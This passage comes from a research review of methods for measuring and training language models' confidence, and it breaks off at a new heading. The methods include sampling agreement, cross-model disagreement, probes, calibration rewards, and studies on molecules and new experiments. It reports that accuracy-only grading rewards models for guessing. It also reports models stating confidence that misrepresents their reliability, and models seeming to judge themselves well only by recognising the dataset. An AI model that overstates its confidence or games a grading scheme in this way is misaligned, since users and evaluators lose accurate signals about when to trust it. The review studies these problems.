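Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for entropy over the exact wording and 0.70 for the true-or-false method. The models, such as LLaMA 2, are now old, but agreement among sampled answers also did best in Matta and colleagues' 2026 test, with an AUROC of 0.83 from 16 samples per question. However, grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues' program once treated a full date and the year alone as different answers, which made the model look uncertain. An exact speed and a rounded one could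 cause the same problem.

The method cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. If the model always ignores air resistance, all ten replies are 44.3 m/s, the agreement is 100% and the entropy is zero. More samples do not help, because they only measure the spread of the model's own answers more precisely, not the difference between 44.3 and 33.6 m/s. If the model gives 44.3 m/s with a probability of 99%, ten samples will all agree about 90% of the time, and a thousand samples will confirm that the probability is close to 99%.

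Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which vary with random sampling. They explicitly exclude systematic reasoning failures and mistakes learned from the training data. That leaves out some of the most important errors in physical predictions, because a wrong assumption produces the same wrong number whenever the model makes it.

### Disagreement between different models

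A repeated error can still show up if other models do not share it. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, a study led from MIT, compare a model's answers both with each other and with the answers of other models. They score the similarity in meaning of each pair of answers, with 1 for identical meanings, and compute

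$$U_{\text{own}} = 1 - \text{average similarity among the model's own answers}$$

$$U_{\text{total}} = 1 - \text{average similarity to the other models' answers}$$

The difference, $U_{\text{total}} - U_{\text{own}}$, is the part of the uncertainty that repeated sampling misses.

Suppose the first model always answers 44.3 m/s. Of four other models, three always answer 33.6 m/s and one always answers 44.3 m/s. If different speeds have a similarity of 0, then $U_{\text{own}}$ is 0, so the answer looks certain from the first model alone, but comparing it with the other models' answers raises $U_{\text{total}}$ to 0.75.

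Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on ten tasks with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all from different developers. They took two answers from each model, so the method needed no more samples than asking one model ten times. On average, total uncertainty ranked right and wrong answers better than self-agreement did on every task. The largest gain was 0.15 in AUROC, on HotpotQA. Among the 5% of answers with the highest self-agreement, the models disagreed clearly more on the wrong ones than on the right ones. The method also helped with larger models on SimpleQA. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to chance. Both models are now out of date.

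Disagreement was most informative on tasks with a single correct answer, so it suits questions about physical quantities. It worked less well when the models were good at different questions. For example, if the first model correctly answers 33.6 m/s and the other four all answer 44.3 m/s, $U_{\text{total}}$ is 1, and the method flags the correct answer as unreliable.

It also needs the models to make different errors. If all five ignore air resistance, both measures are zero, just as a deep ensemble agrees when its networks share a flaw. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that models with similar training data can hide uncertainty this way. MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* reports that the researchers found it easiest to get suitable models by using ones trained by different companies. That makes shared errors less likely, but these models can still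 learn the same simplification from the same textbooks.

### Probes on internal activations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to read its confidence before it writes anything. As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate model that makes a prediction from these activations. The result depends on what researchers train the probe to predict.

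The probe can also be trained on whether past answers were right. Farquhar and colleagues used such a probe as a comparison, and it had an average AUROC of 0.69. It performed worse on questions from a dataset other than the one it was trained on. This kind of probe can in principle learn to detect repeated errors, but it must be trained on questions that have known answers and resemble the new ones.

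The other option is to train the probe on the model's own samples. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue and drew 100 samples of the next number for each. They trained probes on the activations of the last eight layers. One part of the probe predicts the number's power of ten, and another predicts its value at that scale. Once trained, the probes found the right power of ten more than 90% of the time and closely matched the spread of the samples, without further sampling.

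This saves computation, but the probe, like sampling, can't detect errors the model makes consistently. If the model always answers 44.3 m/s, an accurate probe of this type predicts 44.3 with almost no spread, whether or not that answer is correct.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further, often with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model's good answers. The simplest reward gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that this favours guessing. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero.

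A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, the expected score of answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, for example, the penalty is 3 points. Few tests of language models have worked this way. Of ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

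Scoring by accuracy can discourage caution even in models that developers have already trained to be careful. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers conflict. This reduced errors, but it also cut Gemini 3 Pro's share of right answers from 71% to 61%, so the model would look worse in a ranking by accuracy. When the instructions stated a penalty of one point per error, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

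Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at both stated penalties, 3 and 9 points. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75%. Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. They are about a year old, but they were among the best at the time.

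Right-or-wrong rewards also don't depend on the model's stated confidence. A wrong answer of 44.3 m/s gets no reward whether the model states 50% or 99% confidence in it, so training does not directly correct the stated confidence. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, but that comparison alone does not show which part of the later training caused the change.

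### A reward for accurate confidence

To train stated confidence, developers need a reward that depends on it. Let $q$ be the stated confidence and let the outcome be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common choice is $-(q-\text{outcome})^2$, the negative of one term in the Brier score. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$-\left[p(q-1)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right]$$

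Multiplying out the bracket gives $q^2 - 2pq + p$, so the expected reward is

$$-(q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on $q$. The first is never positive and reaches zero only when $q = p$. The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by stating the true chance that its answer is right. For a single answer, this chance is the share of right answers among all the cases that look the same to the model.

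Suppose an answer of 33.6 m/s has a 70% chance of being right. With the squared penalty, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, stating 50% gives 0.25, and stating 100% gives 0.30, so the model does best by stating 70%. If the penalty were the plain distance between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome, stating 70% would give 0.42 and stating 100% only 0.30, so the model would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

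The squared penalty has a loophole when it is the only reward. A model could answer "1,000 m/s" with 0% confidence and never lose anything. Damani and colleagues close the loophole by adding one point for a right answer. The expected reward at $q = p$ is then

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

which increases with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. A logarithmic penalty also favours the true chance, but it can be so large that the extra point does not close the loophole. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence would earn zero.

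### What the training achieves

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model by current standards, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from many of these questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete information. They trained one version with the right-or-wrong reward and another with the combined reward, then tested both on HotpotQA and six other question sets, which covered trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

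| | HotpotQA: right answers | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other tests: right answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The right-or-wrong version gets the same scores as a model that states 100% confidence after every answer. When 63% of answers are right, such a model has a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The right-or-wrong version's calibration on HotpotQA improved only because its accuracy rose somewhat closer to its confidence. On the other tests, its accuracy barely changed and its calibration worsened.

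The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Much of that improvement may come from learning the average success rate, since a model that always stated that rate, 62%, as its confidence would have no calibration error. Such a model would have a Brier score of 0.24. The trained model had a better score of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.69, both of which indicate that its confidence carried some information about individual answers.

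The results on the other tests matter more for scientific prediction. The reward requires known answers, and nobody has those for an untested alloy, so a model has to transfer what it learned from other questions. Some of the improvement transferred, but the calibration error was still large, at 0.21. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question on these tests, the confidences in conflicting answers often added up to more than 100%.

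On HotpotQA, changing the reward reduced calibration error more than the instruction to reflect did. Asking the right-or-wrong version to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the version with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without such an analysis. A separate network, trained to predict whether the right-or-wrong version's answers were correct, had an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA, but its AUROC on the other tests was 0.58, compared with 0.68 for the model trained to state its own confidence.

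### Deciding whether to attempt a question

Sometimes a user only needs to know whether to rely on the model at all. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem themselves or pass it to a stronger system. To find out which problems a model could solve, they had it try each one five times. They counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three did.

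Training can change the ability that the model is supposed to judge. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models to output only the correct decision, the models kept on average 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions left performance almost unchanged. They therefore retested every model's abilities after training and compared its decisions with the new results.

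The decisions were scored with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights both choices equally. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, reinforcement learning raised the score in mathematics from 0.51 to 0.80. Agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.78 without any training, so the trained model's main advantage was that it needed only about 150 tokens and no attempted solutions. The gains in science were smaller. For the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reinforcement learning scored 0.57, less than the 0.61 from one form of fine-tuning.

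A model can have the right overall level of confidence and still make poor decisions. One fine-tuned model chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to attempt a problem were correct, so it would have done better by attempting them all.

A related experiment shows how a model can appear to judge itself well by recognising the type of question. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to predict whether another language model would grade their answers "great", "ok" or "bad". The smaller models typically did no better than random guessing, but often improved greatly when the prompt included a report card listing their most common grade on each of five datasets. A model can use the card by identifying the dataset and repeating the listed grade, which would give the same prediction for easy and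 hard problems in that dataset.

### Checking whether the confidences fit together

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if it gives every answer the same confidence. Matta and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators also check whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, stays the same when the wording changes, and follows the rules of probability.

One such rule is that the confidences in answers that exclude each other should add up to no more than 100%. For example, the ball cannot land at both 33.6 and 44.3 m/s. When Matta and colleagues added up their model's stated confidences in all the different answers it had produced to a SimpleQA question, the total differed from 100% by about 500 percentage points on average. The model had often given high confidence to each of many conflicting answers.

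A model's confidence should also not fall when it is given the correct result of an intermediate step, because there is less left to get wrong. In the falling-ball problem, for example, a user could supply the strength of the air resistance, worked out from the terminal speed, and leave the model to calculate the landing speed. Matta and colleagues tested this rule with two-step factual questions. Agreement among samples, the method that ranked answers best, fell on 31% of the questions when the model received the answer to the first step.

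Some of these falls may be due to chance. When the underlying agreement is 50%, the agreement measured from 16 samples typically varies by about 12 percentage points from one set to the next. Matta and colleagues report that many falls were substantial, but they also note that a violation may mean either that the model has no consistent set of probabilities or that it has one its samples do not reflect. In either case, users should be careful about treating the agreement as a probability. Rewording a question changed the agreement by an average of 16 percentage points.

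Neither check requires the correct final answer, so users can apply both to untested predictions, although the second requires the correct result of the first step. But the checks can only reveal inconsistency. A model that always answers 44.3 m/s, with 100% confidence in that speed and 0% in any other, passes the first check. It also passes the second if its confidence stays at 100% after the hint.

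## How well language models' confidence matches their errors on scientific predictions

Consistency checks do not require measured outcomes, but they cannot show whether a language model is less confident when its errors are larger. Testing this requires measured quantities that the model has not memorised. The most direct test is the October 2026 study of molecules by Busch and colleagues, who gave language models and conventional methods the same examples and test cases.

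### Seven language models and eight conventional methods

The study used four datasets. The first contains the lipophilicity of 4,200 molecules, or how strongly each molecule prefers an oily solvent to water. The second records how well molecules block the enzyme BACE-1, and the third, called antiviral, records how well they block the main protease of the virus that causes COVID-19. The fourth, ESOL, contains the solubility in water of 1,128 molecules. Every value is a base-10 logarithm, so an error of 1 means the prediction is wrong by a factor of ten.

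Busch and colleagues set aside 150 test molecules from each dataset and supplied 30 to 1,000 of the others as examples. Each language model predicted every test molecule three times, and the researchers averaged its predictions and stated uncertainties. The seven language models included Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The eight conventional methods included a Gaussian process, two deep ensembles and TabPFN, a network trained on artificial tables so that it can fit a small new table immediately.

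The language models were more accurate than the conventional methods when examples were scarce. With 30 examples, Claude Sonnet 5.5's typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) on lipophilicity was 0.60, or a factor of 4, while TabPFN's was 1.17, or a factor of 15. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also beat every conventional method on the other three datasets. Its lead shrank as the number of examples grew. Between 30 and 1,000 examples, the language models reduced their errors on lipophilicity by 18% to 37%, while TabPFN and one of the deep ensembles reduced theirs by 46% to 48%.

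This pattern suggests that the language models started with useful knowledge. Without any examples, their guesses on the three datasets other than ESOL had rank correlations with the measured values of 0.09 to 0.83, depending on the model and dataset. Asking for more reasoning did not consistently change their accuracy.

### How well the stated uncertainty ranked the errors

On the three datasets the language models had not memorised, the rank correlation between their stated uncertainty and their actual error was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and never above 0.46. The conventional methods' uncertainties tracked error about as well, so knowing chemistry did not give the language models a comparable lead in judging their own predictions. More examples improved the predictions but did not clearly improve the ranking.

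A correlation of 0.3 sounds poor, but even perfect knowledge of which molecules are difficult would not produce a value near 1. Suppose that half the molecules are hard, with typical errors twice as large as on the easy half, and that the errors are normally distributed. A randomly chosen hard molecule then has a larger error than a randomly chosen easy one with probability

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan 2 \approx 0.70$$

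A model that knew exactly which molecules were hard, and stated one uncertainty for them and a smaller one for the rest, would have a rank correlation of

$$\rho = \sqrt{3}\,(0.70 - 0.5) \approx 0.35$$

If the errors on the hard half were three times as large, the correlation would be 0.51. Nobody knows how much the true difficulty of the test molecules varies, so the observed correlations cannot be used to tell how much the models missed. The comparison with conventional methods is more informative because the language models and the conventional methods were tested on the same molecules.

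The table compares Claude Sonnet 5.5 with TabPFN at 30 examples. Each entry is the language model's value minus TabPFN's, with a 95% interval in brackets. The language model did better where an entry is negative in the two error columns or positive in the ranking column.

| | Typical error | Rank correlation | Typical error of the most certain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity | −0.50 (−0.60 to −0.41) | +0.26 (+0.09 to +0.43) | −0.63 (−0.77 to −0.51) |
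| BACE-1 | −0.23 (−0.34 to −0.13) | −0.02 (−0.13 to +0.09) | −0.17 (−0.30 to −0.05) |
| Antiviral | −0.10 (−0.18 to −0.03) | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.00) | −0.08 (−0.16 to +0.02) |

Busch and colleagues describe the language models' ranking as better than the conventional one on lipophilicity and about equal on the other two datasets. "About equal" is somewhat too favorable for the antiviral molecules. With 30 examples, four of the seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, ranked their errors worse than TabPFN did, and the intervals for those differences exclude zero. But the intervals are wide, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons.

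Some of the conventional models in the comparison were also weak with 30 examples. The Gaussian process could not estimate its settings properly, and in 4 of 12 cases it predicted the average of the examples for every molecule, with the same error bar each time.

The language models' stated uncertainties correlated more strongly with a test molecule's similarity to its nearest example than their errors did. At 30 examples, the median rank correlation was −0.56 for the uncertainties and −0.21 for the errors. The models gave lower uncertainties for molecules more similar to an example, but this similarity was a poor guide to accuracy. A Gaussian process also gives lower uncertainties for such molecules, by construction.

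The spread of three repeated predictions for each molecule ranked the errors better than the stated uncertainty in only 8 of 126 combinations of model, dataset and number of examples. Sampling worked well on factual questions in the test by Matta and colleagues, but that test used 16 samples, which may explain the apparent conflict.

### Using only the most certain half

A chemist who wants to avoid laboratory work might trust the predictions that a model is most certain of and measure the rest. The error of the trusted half depends on both accuracy and ranking:

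$$\text{error of the trusted half} = \text{overall error} \times (1 - \text{gain})$$

where the gain is the share of the error that selection removes. Suppose one model has an overall error of 0.9 and a gain of 20%, and another has an overall error of 1.0 and a gain of 40%. The trusted halves have errors of 0.72 and 0.60, so the less accurate model is the better choice for this purpose.

The results were similar for the antiviral molecules. From 60 examples on, TabPFN's gain was 33% to 51%, while the language models' median gain was 16% to 32%. The language models' lead in accuracy disappeared when the comparison covered only the trusted half. On BACE-1, the best language models were level with TabPFN or slightly ahead. Lipophilicity was the only case where the best language model's trusted half was clearly the most accurate, and TabPFN caught up at 1,000 examples.

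The trusted half of Claude Sonnet 5.5's lipophilicity predictions hardly improved with more examples. Busch and colleagues infer that these predictions rest mostly on what the model learned in training, which may not extend to less familiar molecules. TabPFN also needs much less computation, taking 9 to 17 seconds on an ordinary processor to fit 30 examples and at most 98 seconds to fit 1,000.

Another use of uncertainty is active learning, in which a chemist measures the molecules the model is least certain about and adds the results to its examples. The researchers think the strongest language models would probably work better for this when a chemist has up to about 120 measurements, because they predict more accurately and rank their errors about as well. That is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by running active learning.

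They did not assess calibration either, so we cannot tell from their results whether 68% of the measured values fell inside the stated one-sigma intervals. Conventional methods are not automatically calibrated. One deep ensemble's actual errors were 4 to 27 times as large as the spread among its networks. A user with some spare measurements could correct this by rescaling the error bars.

### A dataset the models had memorised

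Memorisation can make a model's self-assessment look better than it is, as the solubility dataset ESOL shows. Busch and colleagues asked each language model for the published solubility of every test molecule, to three significant figures, without giving it any examples. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reproduced 37% of the values exactly, and six of the seven models matched the published digits more often than expected by chance. The same test found no significant recall on the other three datasets, and none of their test molecules appeared in seven open collections of training text.

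On ESOL, more examples barely helped the language models. Claude Sonnet 5.5's typical error was 0.30 with 30 examples and 0.29 with 976, while TabPFN's fell from 0.97 to 0.51. This lack of improvement does not prove that a model is recalling the answers, because GLM 5.3 Flash, the one model that passed the memory test, also barely improved, and its error was much higher, at about 0.73.

The rank correlations were higher on ESOL than elsewhere, at about 0.4 to 0.6. A model that recalls some values and has to work out the others has an easy way to tell good answers from bad ones. These correlations are therefore weak evidence of how well a model's confidence would match its errors on an untested alloy, which has no measured values to recall.

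ESOL is also the only dataset for which the study reports the length of the error bars relative to the errors. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 976 examples. A molecule counts as recalled if at least one of the seven models reproduced its published value. The last column assumes normally distributed errors.

| | Typical error | Typical ratio of error to stated uncertainty | Implied coverage of one-sigma intervals |
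|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled molecules | 0.20 | 0.42 | 98% |
| Molecules no model recalled | 0.40 | 1.27 | 57% |
| All test molecules | 0.29 | 0.87 | 75% |

The model stated smaller uncertainties for the molecules it recalled, but its error bars were still much too wide for them. For the other molecules, its error bars were too narrow. These faults nearly cancel when all the molecules are combined, so the error bars appear slightly too wide overall, which hides the model's overconfidence on the molecules it had to predict. Recall may not fully explain why the model's errors were smaller on the recalled molecules, because TabPFN, which had no access to published values, also made smaller errors on them.

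### Predicting the results of new experiments

In the molecule study, the language models had examples of the quantity they were predicting. *SciPredict*, from April 2026, tests them on a harder task, predicting the result of an experiment from a description of the set-up. Its 405 questions come from physics, biology and chemistry papers that appeared after March 2025, later than the training data of the models tested, and the models could not search the web. One question asks for the time constant of an electric current in a thin film of bismuth vanadate when a light switches on. Others offer three or four possible outcomes or ask for a free-form description.

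The 15 models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and scientists in the relevant fields got about 20%. Both groups also gave ratings from 1 to 5, including how confident they were in each answer and how feasible it was to predict the outcome without doing the experiment. According to the paper's summary, the models were right about 20% of the time whatever ratings they gave, while the scientists' accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% as their ratings increased.

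The experts' accuracy rose with their feasibility ratings, but their confidence in their own answers was much less informative. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each rating, with the number of questions in brackets, when neither people nor models received extra background information. It omits ratings that a model used for at most one question. The AUROC is calculated from these percentages and counts.

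| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, by feasibility | 3% (65) | 6% (135) | 12% (49) | 27% (107) | 76% (49) | 0.83 |
| Experts, by confidence | 12% (50) | 13% (96) | 17% (92) | 29% (147) | 30% (20) | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.2, by confidence | – | 8% (83) | – | 24% (318) | – | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, by confidence | 4% (8) | 17% (137) | – | 28% (236) | 17% (24) | 0.56 |
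| Gemini 3 Pro, by confidence | – | – | – | 25% (234) | 26% (171) | 0.51 |

The experts' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than the models' confidence did. The experts had an AUROC of 0.62 and GPT-5.2 had 0.58, a difference that could be due to chance because the sampling error is about 0.04 with about 80 right answers. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the 15 models, rated its confidence 4 or 5 on almost every answer, and its answers rated 5 were no more likely to be right than those rated 4.

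The experts' feasibility ratings had an AUROC of 0.83, far above the models' own, which were 0.57 for GPT-5.2, 0.54 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.53 for Claude Opus 4.5. The experts' ratings also helped predict when Claude Opus 4.5 would be right. It correctly answered 48% of the questions to which experts gave the highest feasibility rating and 12% of those to which they gave the lowest. Sorting its answers by the experts' ratings gives an AUROC of 0.64, higher than sorting them by either of its own ratings. The set-ups therefore contained information about how predictable the outcomes were, which the model did not use well.

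GPT-5.2's confidence is modestly informative about its accuracy, partly because it varies with the type of question. Its average confidence was 2.8 on numerical questions, 4.0 on multiple-choice questions and 3.8 on free-form ones. It used almost only ratings of 2 and 4, so about 69 of its 83 low-confidence answers must have been to numerical questions, the hardest type for GPT-5.2 and for most of the other models. If its confidence had depended only on question type, it would have got about 14% right at a rating of 2 and 22% at a rating of 4. It actually got 8% and 24% right, so question type accounts for roughly half of the difference in accuracy between the two ratings.

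Question format cannot explain the experts' feasibility ratings in the same way, because experts got 76% right on the questions they rated most feasible but no more than 27% on any one format. Part of their success may come from having read about a particular system, in which case the ratings reflect what they knew as well as how predictable the outcome was.

A second experiment in *SciPredict* tested whether giving the models better information raises their confidence. Specialists wrote down the background facts a person would need to predict each outcome. Adding these facts to the prompt raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, but confidence stayed roughly the same. The models could usually answer questions about these facts without being given them, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 95% correctly. When the models wrote their own background notes first, most became less accurate.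 Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 29% to 26%, while its average confidence rose slightly, from 4.22 to 4.29.

These models are about a year old, and in April 2026 the *SciPredict* leaderboard listed none released in 2026. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Newer models may well predict more outcomes correctly, but that alone would not make their ratings more informative.

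### A test in which confidence did track accuracy

An older study points the other way. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from 200 abstracts of recent papers in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each question asks which of two versions of an abstract is the original. The other version has a substantially different result but still reads coherently.

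Fifteen models, including versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, chose correctly 81% of the time on average. The 171 human experts chose correctly 63% of the time, or 66% among those who rated their expertise on a question highest. Every model was right more often when it was more confident.

Luo and colleagues calculated the models' confidence from perplexity instead of having the models state it. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and is the exponential of the mean negative log-likelihood of the text's tokens. The version with the lower perplexity is the model's choice, and the difference between the two perplexities is its confidence. In the paper's example, the versions have perplexities of 1.459 and 2.173, so the model chooses the first with a confidence of 0.714. This number is not a probability. Luo and colleagues call the models calibrated, but their analysis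 shows only that accuracy rises with confidence, so confidence can help rank predictions by how likely they are to be correct.

A model might do well on such a test without predicting anything, either because it saw the papers in training or because the altered sentences sound less natural. The researchers found no sign of memorisation, and the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they must have used the background and methods as well. But an abstract's authors already know the result when they write its opening, and their wording may hint at it. *SciPredict* reduces this problem by having specialists extract the set-up and separate it from the outcome.

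### Why the two tests disagree

One difference is the room for luck. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the others, with a chance $g$ of guessing right. Its accuracy is $k + (1-k)g$. Even if it always knew when it was guessing, its lucky guesses would look exactly like its unlucky ones. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

$$\frac{k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k)g}{k + (1-k)g}$$

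An average BrainBench model chooses between two options with 81% accuracy, so $k$ is about 0.63 and the limit is 0.89. Gemini 3 Pro answers the four-option multiple-choice questions in *SciPredict* with 36% accuracy, so $k$ is about 0.15 and the limit is 0.71. Lucky guesses don't fully explain Gemini 3 Pro's overall AUROC of 0.51, however, because it is far below that limit and guessing rarely helps on the 60% of questions that aren't multiple-choice.

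The grading may also have hidden some of what the models knew. In *SciPredict*, a free-form answer earns full credit only if it meets every criterion that the specialists set. One question about fear learning in mice has seven criteria. A model with an independent 80% chance of meeting each one would have only a 21% chance of meeting them all. If it rated its confidence in meeting each criterion instead of its confidence in the whole answer, it would look badly overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro earned 38% of the available credit on free-form questions, but only 22% of its answers were completely right. The molecule study avoids this problem because it measures the size of each error instead of counting right and wrong answers.

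The studies also measured confidence in different ways. A perplexity difference can take any value, whereas the ratings in *SciPredict* had five levels, of which Gemini 3 Pro used two. In the molecule study, however, each model's written error bars took between 7 and 37 different values per set of replies and carried some information about the errors.

Token probabilities are not always informative either. In the crystal study by Ozawa and colleagues, the digit probabilities tracked the errors only after fine-tuning. A likely explanation for the contrast with neuroscience is that the models there were trained on many neuroscience abstracts, so the probability they assign to an abstract reflects what is usual in the field. Without fine-tuning, the probability of a string of digits may reflect little more than which numbers are common in text.

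Training a model for conversation does not by itself stop its confidence from tracking its accuracy. Luo and colleagues found that conversational versions of models were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the basic versions, but their confidence still tracked their accuracy. Such training could in principle have made confidence less reliable in *SciPredict*, where every model is built to answer questions, than in BrainBench, where many are not.

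The difference in subject matter is the hardest to assess. BrainBench covers only neuroscience, while just 19 of the 405 questions in *SciPredict* are about neuroscience. Chemistry was the hardest of *SciPredict*'s three subjects for most models and for the experts, who answered 9% of chemistry questions correctly, compared with 26% in physics. But the molecule study found a weak but real signal in confidence about chemical quantities, so chemistry itself does not make confidence useless.

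Luck, grading and read-out probably all contribute, but the two studies used different models and different questions, so their results cannot show how much each matters. An experimenter could separate their effects by giving the same model the same questions in both forms and reading its confidence in both ways. The BrainBench method cannot be used as it stands for most physical predictions, because it needs two complete accounts of the result, and someone who asks for the corrosion rate of a new alloy has none.

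Luo and colleagues also found that models tended to agree on which questions were difficult. The average rank correlation of question difficulty was 0.75 between two models, compared with 0.15 between a model and the human experts. A second language model may therefore share the first one's mistakes, and is more likely to do so than a human expert.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these scores assume that the answer key is right. Suppose a model gives correct answers with probability $a$, the key is wrong for a share $w$ of the questions, and a mistaken answer never happens to match a mistaken key. The measured accuracy is then

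$$a(1-w)$$

A model that gives its answers 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated. If 10% of the answers in the answer key are wrong, the model's measured accuracy is 85.5%, and it appears overconfident by 9.5 percentage points. A developer who used this key to reward accurate confidence would train the model to give 85.5%, the chance that it matches the key, instead of the 95% chance that it is right.

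Errors in the answer key also distort the ranking, and the distortion grows as models improve. The table assumes a model that gives high confidence to every right answer and low confidence to every wrong one, so its true AUROC is 1. It also assumes that the key is wrong for 5% of the questions.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of marked errors that are really errors in the key | Measured AUROC |
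|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 1% | 0.99 |
| 60% | 57% | 7% | 0.97 |
| 90% | 86% | 31% | 0.84 |
| 99% | 94% | 83% | 0.58 |

At an accuracy of 99%, five out of six answers marked wrong are actually right, and the model gave them with high confidence. An evaluator would conclude that the model can hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones, even though it distinguishes them perfectly. A benchmark that current models have nearly solved is therefore a poor test of their self-assessment unless someone has checked the answer key.

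This cannot explain the flat ratings in *SciPredict*, where accuracy is near the top row of the table. Its answer key has a different weakness, because each answer is the result of one published experiment, which another laboratory might not reproduce. If the result didn't hold up, a model that predicted the reproducible result would be marked wrong. Experts' answers matched the key 76% of the time on the questions they considered most feasible, so the key can be wrong for at most about a quarter of those, unless the experts made the same mistakes as the papers. There is no such limit for the other questions.

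To get a fair estimate, the evaluator has to recheck both the questions on which a confident model disagrees with the answer key and a random sample of the answers that match the key. Errors in the key are most common among the disagreements, so rechecking those is efficient. But rechecking only those favours the model, because some of its wrong answers match errors in the key and count as correct. This sometimes happens by chance on a multiple-choice test, and a model that has memorised the benchmark may also repeat its mistakes.

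## What a language model's confidence responds to

The tests on molecules and new experiments measured how closely language models' confidence follows their errors, but they don't show what causes the match. A model may be less confident because its equation doesn't fit the problem, because its training text rarely covered the topic, or because something in the wording or numbers makes the answer look odd. The cause matters most for untested alloys and unbuilt aircraft, because such a problem can look familiar even when the physics has changed.

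### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a force sets an object's speed instead of its acceleration, so that speed in metres per second equals force in newtons divided by mass in kilograms. A language model reads a description of how objects move under this law, then predicts the speed of a 2 kg block after someone has pushed it with 6 newtons for 4 seconds. Ordinary physics gives 6 × 4 / 2 = 12 m/s, and the invented law gives 6 / 2 = 3 m/s.

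| | If confidence follows the physics | If it follows familiarity with the topic | If it follows the look of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers 12 m/s | Low | High, because the problem resembles a textbook exercise | High if the working reads well |
| The model answers 3 m/s | High | Equally high | High if the working reads well |
| The prompt also mentions a floor area of 12 m² | No change | Little change | May change, because the number matches an answer |

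Ordinary test questions can't easily distinguish these explanations, because models tend to write both correctly and fluently about familiar topics. More than one explanation can also be true of the same model.

### Irrelevant numbers

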